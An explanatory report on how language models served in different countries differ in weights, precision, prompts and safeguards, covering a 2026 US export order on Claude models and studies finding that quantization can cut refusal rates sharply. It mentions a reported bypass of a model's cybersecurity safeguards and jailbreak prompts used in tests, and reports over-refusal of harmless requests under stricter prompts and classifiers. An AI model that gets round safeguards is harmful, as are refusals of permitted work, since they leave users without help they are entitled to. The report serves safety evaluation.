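# Serving different model versions in different jurisdictions, and whether their safety behaviour stays the same

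## What counts as a version of a model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models. Companies sell access to a model in different countries under a single product name, but users may not all get the same system. A cloud company may have compressed the model to fit cheaper chips, a developer may have retrained it to suit one country's law, or the model may run with a different filter. Developers run their main safety tests on one form of the model.

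The original is the form of the model that went through safety testing. A variant is any served form that differs from it in weights, numerical precision, instructions or safeguards. The difference matters for policy because a regulator may read a safety report about the original while people in the regulator's country use variants.

Lawyers and engineers also distinguish the model from the system around it, though often loosely. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a working definition after screening 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It defines a model as the trained parameters and the architecture that uses them, and a system as one or more models, an interface, and the configuration that connects these parts. Courts have decided cases on this distinction. In the AlienChat case in China, a court convicted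 an app's developers of producing obscene material and found their system at fault because components outside the model had led the model to produce the material.

### The layers of a served model

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training has adjusted, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. A provider can therefore use the same name for models with different weights in different countries. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls weights open if anyone can freely download them. Local companies can also alter models with open weights and serve the altered copies.

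Precision is the number of bits used to store each weight, commonly 16 in the developer's release. A host can store the same weights in 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but adds rounding error. Hosts have good reason to do this in countries where advanced chips are scarce. Customers often cannot tell what precision they are being served. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the hosting company Together AI disclosed that it served OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while its competitor Groq did not disclose the precision at which it served the same weights. *compar:IA* (2026) lists undisclosed versions at 8 bits or lower among the things that the operators of the French government's model-comparison site could not fully control.

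Sampling settings, mainly temperature, control how the software picks the next token. At a temperature of 0 it always takes the most probable token, and higher values let it pick less probable ones. A local reseller may set a different default, which can greatly affect some models. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026), GLM-5's score dropped from 60% to 34% at a temperature of 0.3. This tested skill at a narrow task, so it doesn't show how much refusals would change. Some developers don't allow these settings to be changed. In the experiments of *Privacy Conductor* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 rejected sampling settings, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and the OpenAI models accepted them.

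The system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. An operator can use it to name the country, set the language, summarise local law or rule out a topic. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested what such text does to refusals. They kept the test requests fixed for each of 13 models, varied only the system prompt, and borrowed two quantities from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling signals from noise. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones that it refuses, and let z convert a share into its position on the standard normal curve. Then

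d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

d′ measures how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion c measures its overall bias against refusing, so a model with a lower c refuses more requests of both kinds.

System prompts mostly changed c. Its average was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusing prompts in all 13 models. Effects on d′ were smaller and varied from model to model. If d′ stays at 2.4, which is within the range of reported averages, switching from the answering prompts to the refusing ones raises refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. So a stricter local prompt probably adds some caution but also increases over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, without making the model better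 at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. However, the three commercial models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, and the prompts were general safety instructions, so prompts about one country's law might have different effects.

Classifiers are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that read the request or the answer and can block it. Abraham and Bucknall note, for example, that Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own service does not have that filter. Classifiers and blocks are the easiest layer to change by location. In January 2026, after a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, its owner announced that it would stop Grok from generating images of real people in revealing clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (quoted by DW). But an announcement is weak evidence that a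 safeguard is in place. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported that free users could still reach the image-editing tool the next morning, though the company had said it was now only for paying subscribers.

Add-on filters do little to restrict how people use open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a person who holds the weights can trivially disable or bypass such a filter.

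Monitoring happens after the model has answered, when the provider searches its logs for patterns of misuse that no single request would reveal. Anthropic, for instance, requires all traffic on its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. Privacy law may limit such logs in some countries but not others, and a developer gets no logs from a copy that someone runs on their own machines.

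The host and the hardware are the last things that can distinguish one version from another. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip under what it calls "strict equivalence standards", according to InfoQ (2025), but a compiler bug on Google's chips still affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. With open-weight models, the hosts are independent companies and the service varies more. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that 23 of the 29 providers in their sample offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. They argued that a customer buys a combination of eight things, including the provider, the usable context length and the time of the call. They measured speed, price and compatibility but not safety behaviour, so their study gives reason to suspect that refusals differ too, but no estimate of how much.

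### Four kinds of variant

Changes at these layers produce four kinds of variant, and each has its own usual cause.

A quantized variant is the original model with its weights stored in fewer bits. People quantize models because memory is limited and chips are expensive. A build is a single compressed file made with a particular method, bit width and software. Builds of the same model can differ noticeably. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compared two independently made builds of the small model Llama-3.2-1B, both compressed to roughly 2 bits. On a test of whether the model could still define rare words, one build lost 61.1% of its score and the other lost 43.6%.

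A distilled variant is a smaller student model trained on the outputs of a larger teacher. Developers usually distil a model to cut costs, and sometimes because they lack access to the teacher's weights. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a version of Meta's Llama trained on outputs from R1, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its weights are not copied from R1's, so it is harder to decide whether it counts as a version of R1 than it would be for a compressed file of R1 itself.

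Regional tuning adapts a model to one country's law, language and customs through further training or instructions. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version for the United Arab Emirates that would fit the country's dialect, culture and law.

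The remaining kind keeps the same weights and changes the safeguards around them, usually because of concerns about misuse, local law or export controls such as the 2026 order on Claude models. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Mythos went to a small group of vetted organisations with some safeguards lifted. Fable went to everyone, with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Anthropic assessed the alignment of Mythos and inferred that Fable's would be similar because the weights were the same. That inference is reasonable for the more than 95% of Fable sessions in which no classifier redirected a request, but it doesn't cover the rest, where part of what the user read came from Opus 4.8.

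Real deployments mix these kinds of version. A company might distil a model, compress the result to 4 bits and then add a prompt about local law. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) therefore treats every combination of weights, quantization and sampling settings as a separate system and records a digital fingerprint of the files.

### How refusal gets into the weights

After its first round of training, a model has learned only to predict text, and it will continue instructions for making a poison as readily as a recipe for soup. Developers then fine-tune it on sample conversations in which harmful requests are refused. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, people or other models grade them against written rules, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to favour answers with better grades. The resulting tendency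 to refuse is spread across the same weights as everything else the model does, rather than stored as a list of forbidden topics, so any procedure that changes the weights might change it. The tendency can also be shallow. *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites work in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse.

Developers use "alignment" to mean that a model behaves as its makers intend. Refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, telling the truth and treating groups of people evenly are alignment properties because a developer chooses them as targets, trains towards them and can measure the result. They differ from capabilities such as skill at mathematics, and a variant can keep either while losing the other. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives examples of such targets. Some are hard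 rules that no user or customer can override, mostly prohibitions on serious harm. Others, including truthfulness and objectivity, are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A local operator's system prompt can therefore legitimately change some properties of a model but not others.

OpenAI also concedes that its models do not fully match the document. Training can lag behind the rules or accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it never covers every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in an unfamiliar situation, such as use in a country whose language and laws barely appeared in training.

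### Three meanings of consistency

When a company says that its model behaves consistently across countries, it could mean any of three things.

The strictest definition of a version requires identical outputs, meaning that the same request always returns the same text. A served model often fails this test even when compared with itself. *Privacy Conductor* set the temperature to 0 wherever OpenAI's service allowed it and attributed the remaining variation to the machinery. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, the two builds of Llama-3.2-1B gave identical definitions for only 63 of 429 words at 16 bits, before any heavy compression. Different wording is a useful hint that something has changed, but nearly every provider would fail a safety standard that required identical outputs.

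Equal rates is a less demanding standard. A tester sends a fixed set of prompts to the original and the variant and compares a measure such as the refusal rate, the share of prompts each declines. The shift is the difference in percentage points. Harmful and harmless prompts need separate rates because, as Gupta and Tanwisuth show, a rise in refusals may mean better judgement or just more refusing. Changes in opposite directions can still cancel out within a rate, so testers also measure churn, the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction.

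Versions can also count as the same if they apply the same rules to different local facts. This meaning allows the most variation in wording and requires the most judgement. The answers should differ wherever the facts do. The result depends on how the rule is worded. Under "obey local law", a variant that hides a massacre at a government's request would pass. OpenAI sets a narrower rule for ChatGPT: localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts, and the answer must tell the user when the law has forced an omission. These two requirements conflict somewhat, since leaving out a fact can upset the balance even if the user is told.

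An invented example shows how the meanings of "version" differ. Suppose pharmacies in country A sell a sleeping pill called Sovarin, which country B has banned. A user asks how to order Sovarin online and how much is safe to take. The original model, tested on users in A, explains how to buy it from a licensed pharmacy and gives the usual dose.

A quantized copy in B returns the same answer as the original, word for word, so it passes a test for identical outputs and shows no shift in refusals. But the original's answer followed a rule, roughly "help with lawful purchases, decline unlawful ones, and always give safety information". The purchase is unlawful in B, so the copy broke that rule by helping with it.

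A regionally tuned variant in B might explain that selling the pill is illegal there, decline to help with the order, and still give the safe dose and the signs of an overdose. This response would be correct under the rule, but its text would be different, and the variant's refusal rate would be higher across a hundred questions of this type, so a tester who saw only the rates would report a problem. The variant could respond this way only if it had information about the user's location, most likely from the system prompt.

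A distilled variant might fail even though it refuses as often as the original. Suppose each model refuses 20 prompts in a test set of 100, with no overlap. The variant refuses the lawful question about Sovarin in A and helps with a request that the original declined. The shift is zero because the refusal rate is the same, but the churn is 40% because the models differ on 40 of the 100 prompts.

Which of these changes, then, move refusal, honesty and even treatment, and how would anyone know?

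## Export controls, compute limits and the choice to split a model

Training a large model costs far more than serving it to one extra customer, so developers usually prefer to sell the same model everywhere. They make separate versions when a government restricts who may use the model, a country's law requires different behaviour, or the available computers do not have enough memory for the original. The same pressures sometimes lead a developer to keep a model out of a country or switch it off for everyone.

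### One product or several

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, set out when to expect companies to follow the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, outside the EU. Companies often follow EU rules elsewhere because one product is cheaper to run than two, a tendency called the "Brussels effect". In their account, a company facing a strict new rule first decides whether the market is still worth serving. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a second, non-compliant product for the rest of the world.

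The second decision compares profits outside the strict market. Put in symbols, the company will sell a single product if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D − I.

R₁ is the revenue that the compliant product earns outside the strict market, and V₁ is the part of the compliance cost that grows with the number of customers there. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for the non-compliant product. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules, D is the cost of building and maintaining two products, and I is the cost of identifying which product each customer should get. The cost of developing the compliant product doesn't appear because the company has already paid it in order to stay in the strict market.

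D depends largely on how early in production the two versions have to diverge, or "fork". A rule about training data can force an early fork, because the company may have to train a new model from scratch. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves allows a very late fork, since it requires only a line of text on the screen. Tesla, for example, responded to a 2018 change in European regulations with a software update that removed some Autopilot functions there, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. For a language model, forking the weights is expensive, forking the system prompt and classifiers is cheap, and fine-tuning is somewhere in between. So when developers make different versions of the largest models for legal reasons, most of those versions will probably share the same weights and differ in their system prompts and classifiers.

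Some countries require companies to store or process data about residents locally. A company that already runs a separate installation for that reason has paid part of D, which makes adapting the model there cheaper.

The evidence on what companies do is mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave US users the rights to delete their data and to take it elsewhere, as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires for Europeans. But Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, expected the Act to have only a limited Brussels effect. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, accepted that the Act would influence other countries, but argued that a side effect would undermine the EU's aim of spreading its values.

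More recent reporting is also mixed. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some US firms have made Europe-only versions of their products. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) covers a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, in which 47% of the firms that cited the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. But a company can cite a law without changing its model, so the 47% figure is weak evidence about how models behave.

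Developers also delay models or withhold them from some jurisdictions. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports the study's finding that 11% of the models reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. The GDPR accounted for most of the delays that had a regulatory cause, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. But the data stop before August 2026, when most of the Act was due to apply. Release dates also don't show whether the EU and UK received the same version as other places.

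### The June 2026 order

The hardest test of this reasoning came from the United States. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving its strongest model for cybersecurity to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The programme started with 50 partners. In early June, according to Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026), Anthropic was extending it to more than 150 further organisations and more than 15 countries, subject to security checks.

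On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. The pair is an example of a late fork.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

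The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier AI model. Export law can apply even inside the US, because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as exporting it (a "deemed export"), wherever that person is. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the rule could cover a foreign employee whose office software sends requests to the model in the background.

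The government gave national security as its reason. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, officials feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get past their safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic cleared to release Mythos AI to 100 US firms* (2026) adds a wider concern about military intelligence users in China and Russia. Anthropic later traced the order, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, instead linked it to a jailbreak posted on X on 10 June, though both may have played a part.

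Anthropic obeyed but objected that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that if governments recalled models for this, no leading developer could release anything new. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same flaws. This supports its claim that the bypass added little danger, but Anthropic was judging its own product, and officials had only outlined their side.

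The order applied only to foreigners, yet Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Stanciuc adds that the models ran on a shared cloud service, which made selective enforcement impractical.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected I, the cost of identifying customers, to be low because they thought a company could satisfy a regulator by checking the customer's IP address, which gives a rough location, or by using a regional app store. These methods work for rules about where a person is but not for rules about nationality, because a French engineer and an American one in the same Chicago office connect from the same address. On 12 June no affordable check could have told them apart, so Anthropic couldn't split its service.

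The company also could not offer one compliant product worldwide, because the order barred foreigners from every version. It could not leave the strict market, the other option in Siegmann and Anderljung's analysis, because the regulator was its own government.

Access came back in two stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Reuters (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, all in the United States (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). Anthropic said it was still working with the government on access for its international Glasswing partners.

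The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. It gave no figure for that increase. As at launch, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8.

The July version of Fable was therefore a variant of the one Anthropic launched in June. It had the same name and Anthropic announced no change to the weights, but it probably refused harmless coding requests more often.

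A demand from one government had changed the product for users in every country. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they expected US legislation to be less strict than the EU's. They did not consider a sudden order under existing powers. Their inequality still explains the outcome fairly well. Anthropic had already built the classifier, and a looser version for Americans would have required the nationality check it lacked. Much of the burden of the uniform product also fell on users, who had harmless requests blocked.

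### Who gets the less restricted version

Anthropic has kept the split for Mythos. The model has few customers and is very valuable to them, so an expensive identity check can be worth the cost.

In August, Anthropic gave business customers indirect access to Claude Mythos 5. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that they can have the model scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot prompt the model themselves. Anthropic reasons that misuse is most likely when a person can steer the model directly.

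Anthropic widened direct access on 6 October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers for security professionals, with less blocking than in the company's public models. The tiers now include Mythos 5.2. The help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the conditions.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
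| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

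The tiers change only the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology safeguards stay in place, and some uses, such as extortion and election interference, are forbidden to everyone. A refusal rate for "Mythos 5.2" on security questions therefore means little unless the tester also reports which tier was tested.

Organisations outside the United States seem to have waited longest. Until October, Anthropic gave only some vetted US organisations access to Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. The new application rules accept a passport or national identity card and do not list US citizenship as a requirement, so foreign defenders can apparently now apply. It is unclear how many have succeeded.

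These checks would only partly solve the problem that arose in June. Individual applicants show a government document, but Anthropic accepts driving licences, which do not normally state nationality, as well as passports. For organisations, Anthropic checks the business and the person who applies, but not necessarily every employee who will use the model. A second order against foreign nationals could therefore still force Anthropic to cut off whole companies. Fable has many more users, and they have not gone through this programme.

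### Rules about regions, owners and resellers

EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes two more access rules that took effect in November 2026. From 12 November, Anthropic's usage policy bars the use of Claude in regions the company does not support and by any organisation headquartered or legally registered in one. It also bars organisations that are controlled or majority-owned by people or companies in such a region. A firm in a supported country can therefore lose access because of its shareholders, who cannot be identified from an IP address. Anthropic called the change a clarification of its existing policy.

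OpenAI's rule, in force since 20 November, applies to outside platforms in any region that connect users directly to its models, such as routers, which pass each request to one of several models. These platforms must now get OpenAI's approval, meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. The rule could still matter for consistency between countries, because a person who cannot buy from the developer may go to a reseller, whose settings and filters may differ.

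The US order of June cut people off from a service. A government could instead restrict where copies of a model may run. A developer could then serve its newest model to foreigners from data centres at home, but might need a licence to install it in data centres abroad. A foreign bank that insists on local hosting could end up with an older or openly released model, while app users in the same country get the latest one.

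### Installations outside the developer's own service

Governments and regulated companies often want a model to run on machines that they or a trusted contractor control. A "sovereign cloud" keeps data and operations under one country's jurisdiction. An isolated, or "air-gapped", network has no connection to the public internet. Both setups may run the model's weights without the safeguards that surround them elsewhere.

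Of the defences Anthropic lists for Fable 5, only the trained refusals go wherever the weights go. Classifiers have to run alongside the model, and monitoring requires someone to keep and read records of its use.

According to Anthropic's help page, the Cyber Verification Program normally requires human review of automated safety flags, which Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude among other models, does not yet support. The mention of flags suggests that automated checks do run on Bedrock, but that no person reviews the results. For now, Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations that it has exempted from its data retention rules, so it may not be keeping the traffic of the Bedrock customers who get reduced blocking. Anthropic plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which eligible customers would store the records in their own cloud infrastructure.

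On 30 November Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available through Bedrock in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate region for US government work (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). US citizens operate the infrastructure, which answers the worry about foreign access to the machines, and approved customers can use it for work under ITAR, the US rules on exporting defence technology. But if the general Bedrock terms also apply in GovCloud, Anthropic's staff would see less of how people use the model there than on Anthropic's own platform.

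OpenAI has published less detail. In a security paper for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with national governments, it commits to controlling who can access its models and to evaluating the risks before each deployment. It concedes that some advanced models may be too risky for certain deployment environments, so a partner country might receive a less capable model or none. OpenAI also promises monitoring and auditing, mainly for staff access, but does not say whether the classifiers from its public service would run in a partner's data centre.

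Hosts can also add protection, as Microsoft does with its default content filter on OpenAI's models, so a model hosted outside the developer's own service does not always have weaker safeguards. Safeguards are hardest to maintain on a fully isolated network. The developer could supply classifiers with the weights, but it would receive no live records, and every update would need an approved route into the network. Anthropic needed about two weeks to replace Fable's classifier on its own service, and an isolated copy would have kept the old classifier until somebody installed the new one.

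### Memory, chips and precision

An isolated site also has a fixed stock of hardware, which brings in the other main reason for making variants. A model can run quickly only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that process them, and the size of the weights is simple to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each needs 70 × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 GB of memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB, so the model needs two. At 4.5 bits each, the same weights take 70 × 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 39 GB, and fit on one chip with half its memory free. The extra half bit is there because a common method stores weights in groups of 32 at 4 bits each and adds one 16-bit scaling number per group, which makes (32 × 4 + 16) ÷ 32 = 4.5 bits per weight.

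The spare memory holds the working data the model needs for each conversation. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, this is about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits, or 2.6 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. Two H100s running the 16-bit model have 20 GB left, enough for seven conversations at once. One H100 running the 4.5-bit model has about 41 GB left, enough for 15. Ignoring other overheads, compression lets each chip handle roughly four times as many conversations.

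The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. The controls mainly restrict speed and supply, and don't necessarily leave a buyer with less memory per chip. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with an earlier set of limits, and it had 96 GB, more than the H100. A company that can't buy enough good chips has a strong reason to serve more users with each one, and lowering precision to reduce memory use is among the easiest ways to do it. This is an inference from the memory arithmetic, since hosts seldom explain why they chose a precision. Companies with unlimited access to chips also have a reason to lower precision, because it cuts costs.

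Some developers now compress their models themselves before release. In 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights stored at 4.25 bits each, so the model, which has about 117 billion weights, fits on a single 80 GB chip. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion weights, largely in 4-bit form. Both companies trained their models with the lower precision in place, which lets the weights adjust to the rounding.

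If a developer releases a model in a 4-bit format and ran its safety tests on that file, the 4-bit file is the original. Together AI discloses that it serves gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, which may be what OpenAI released. A host that converted the weights to another format would then be serving a variant. If a developer trained and tested a model at 16 bits, a 4-bit copy contains rounding errors that safety tests of the original did not cover.

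## How quantization changes refusals

When a host converts a 16-bit model to 4 bits, it rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. Refusals depend on these weights, so rounding can disturb refusals even though it doesn't target them. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some compressed models complied with many more harmful requests than the originals, some refused more often, and others hardly changed.

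### Rounding a group of weights

Quantization software usually works on small groups of weights, often 32 or 64 at a time. Suppose the smallest weight in a group is −0.30 and the largest is 0.45. Four bits can encode 2⁴ = 16 values. If the software spaces them evenly across the range, they have 15 gaps between them, so

step = (0.45 − (−0.30)) ÷ 15 = 0.05.

The allowed values run from −0.30 to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. The software stores a weight of 0.12 as 0.10, the nearest allowed value, which gives an error of −0.02. Rounding can't change any weight in this group by more than half a step, or 0.025.

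Rounding a weight of 0.12 to eight bits hardly changes it, because the 256 available values are only about 0.003 apart. Two bits allow only four values, 0.25 apart, so the weight becomes 0.20.

A single large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight here were 1.95 instead of 0.45, the range would be 2.25 and the step would triple to 0.15. Smaller groups limit this effect to fewer weights but need more scaling data. If each group stores its step and starting value as 16-bit numbers, a 4-bit file averages 4.5 bits per weight in groups of 64 and 5 in groups of 32.

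The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest value. GPTQ and AWQ, two common 4-bit methods, first run sample text through the model and use the results to choose the stored values. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those it hasn't reached to make up for the errors so far. For example, it might store 0.12 as 0.15 if earlier errors had pushed the layer's output too low. AWQ finds the inputs to a layer that tend to be largest and, before rounding, scales up the weights that multiply them. The model scales those inputs down by the same factor, so the scaling itself doesn't change the layer's output, but the most influential weights lose less precision.

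GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program that many people use to run models on laptops. Its quantization schemes have names such as Q8_0, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, in which the digit gives the approximate number of bits per weight. The "K" schemes group small blocks of weights into larger ones and compress the blocks' step sizes too. Those ending in "M" also use extra bits for some of the more sensitive parts of the model. Quantizing a model with these schemes can use sample text but doesn't require it.

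These methods are all designed to keep the compressed model's calculations close to the original's, but none of them checks whether the model still refuses the same requests.

### How a small error changes an answer

A model's probabilities for the next token come from the scores it gives each possible token. In an invented example, a model is replying to a harmful request, and for the first token it gives "I", which would begin "I can't help with that", a score of 5.1 and "Sure" a score of 5.0. At a temperature of 0, the software picks the highest-scoring token, "I", and the model refuses.

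Suppose the rounding errors, added up across the whole model, lower the first score by 0.1 and raise the second by 0.1. "Sure" now leads by 5.1 to 5.0. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "Sure" would have risen from 47.5% to 52.5%. This small change reverses the answer at a temperature of 0, and a reply that opens with "Sure" will probably go on to comply. If the scores had been 9.0 and 5.0, the same errors would have cut the lead from 4.0 to 3.8, and the model would still have refused.

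There is some evidence that quantization can break refusals. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites earlier findings that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, and a test in which 4-bit rounding overturned the refusals that were weakest in the original model.

The same error could just as well turn a narrow "Sure" into a refusal, so the only way to know whether the refusal rate rises, falls or stays the same is to measure it.

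### When quality holds and refusals fall

People who compress a model usually check that it still writes and reasons well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether that check can stand in for a safety test. The study covers 51 builds, each a combination of model and format, from six models of up to about 7 billion weights. Kadadekar measured quality mainly with BERTScore, which rates how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer, and tested safety with a set of harmful requests. The baseline was the 16-bit model or, where the study had none, the model's most precise build.

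In nine combinations, BERTScore rose, held steady or fell by less than 2 points, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. A tenth combination narrowly missed the quality limit, and its refusals fell by 11 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
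| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K (near case) | −2.1 | −11.4 |

AWQ and GPTQ did worst, with seven of their 11 builds in the table. A host that looked only at BERTScore would have concluded that GPTQ improved Llama-3.2-1B. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and refusals, which is less dangerous because an ordinary quality check would catch it.

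Q4_K_M did much better. Across its six builds, the refusal rate, based on labels from a language model judge, moved by at most 2.7 points, compared with up to 16 for Q2_K, 51 for GPTQ and 57 for AWQ. Kadadekar still rejected one of the Q4_K_M builds after checking all the safety results, and does not treat any format at 4 bits or below as safe by default.

The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because they depend on how refusals are labelled. The study labelled refusals both with the judge and by matching phrases, and for Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M the two refusal rates differed by 65 points. But when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 responses, it agreed with the first on about 90%, and none of the ten cases changed category. So the large drops are probably real, though a drop of 68 points might have been 55 with other labels.

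A better measure of quality might not have given a reliable warning. Kadadekar compared several measures of quality with several measures of safety, making 36 pairs. In every pair, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. A limit on quality loss that worked for one model could therefore let through a dangerous build of another.

### Opposite shifts in similar models

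Kaya found that quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya compared three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with 4-bit builds of each. The main build used plain rounding to the nearest value, in groups of 64.

Kaya tested them in two settings. In the "free start", the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, and wrote the whole reply itself. In the "forced start", the model received one of 562 plain harmful requests and continued a compliant reply whose first eight tokens Kaya had supplied. The forced start shows how reliably a model refuses even after its reply has begun to comply.

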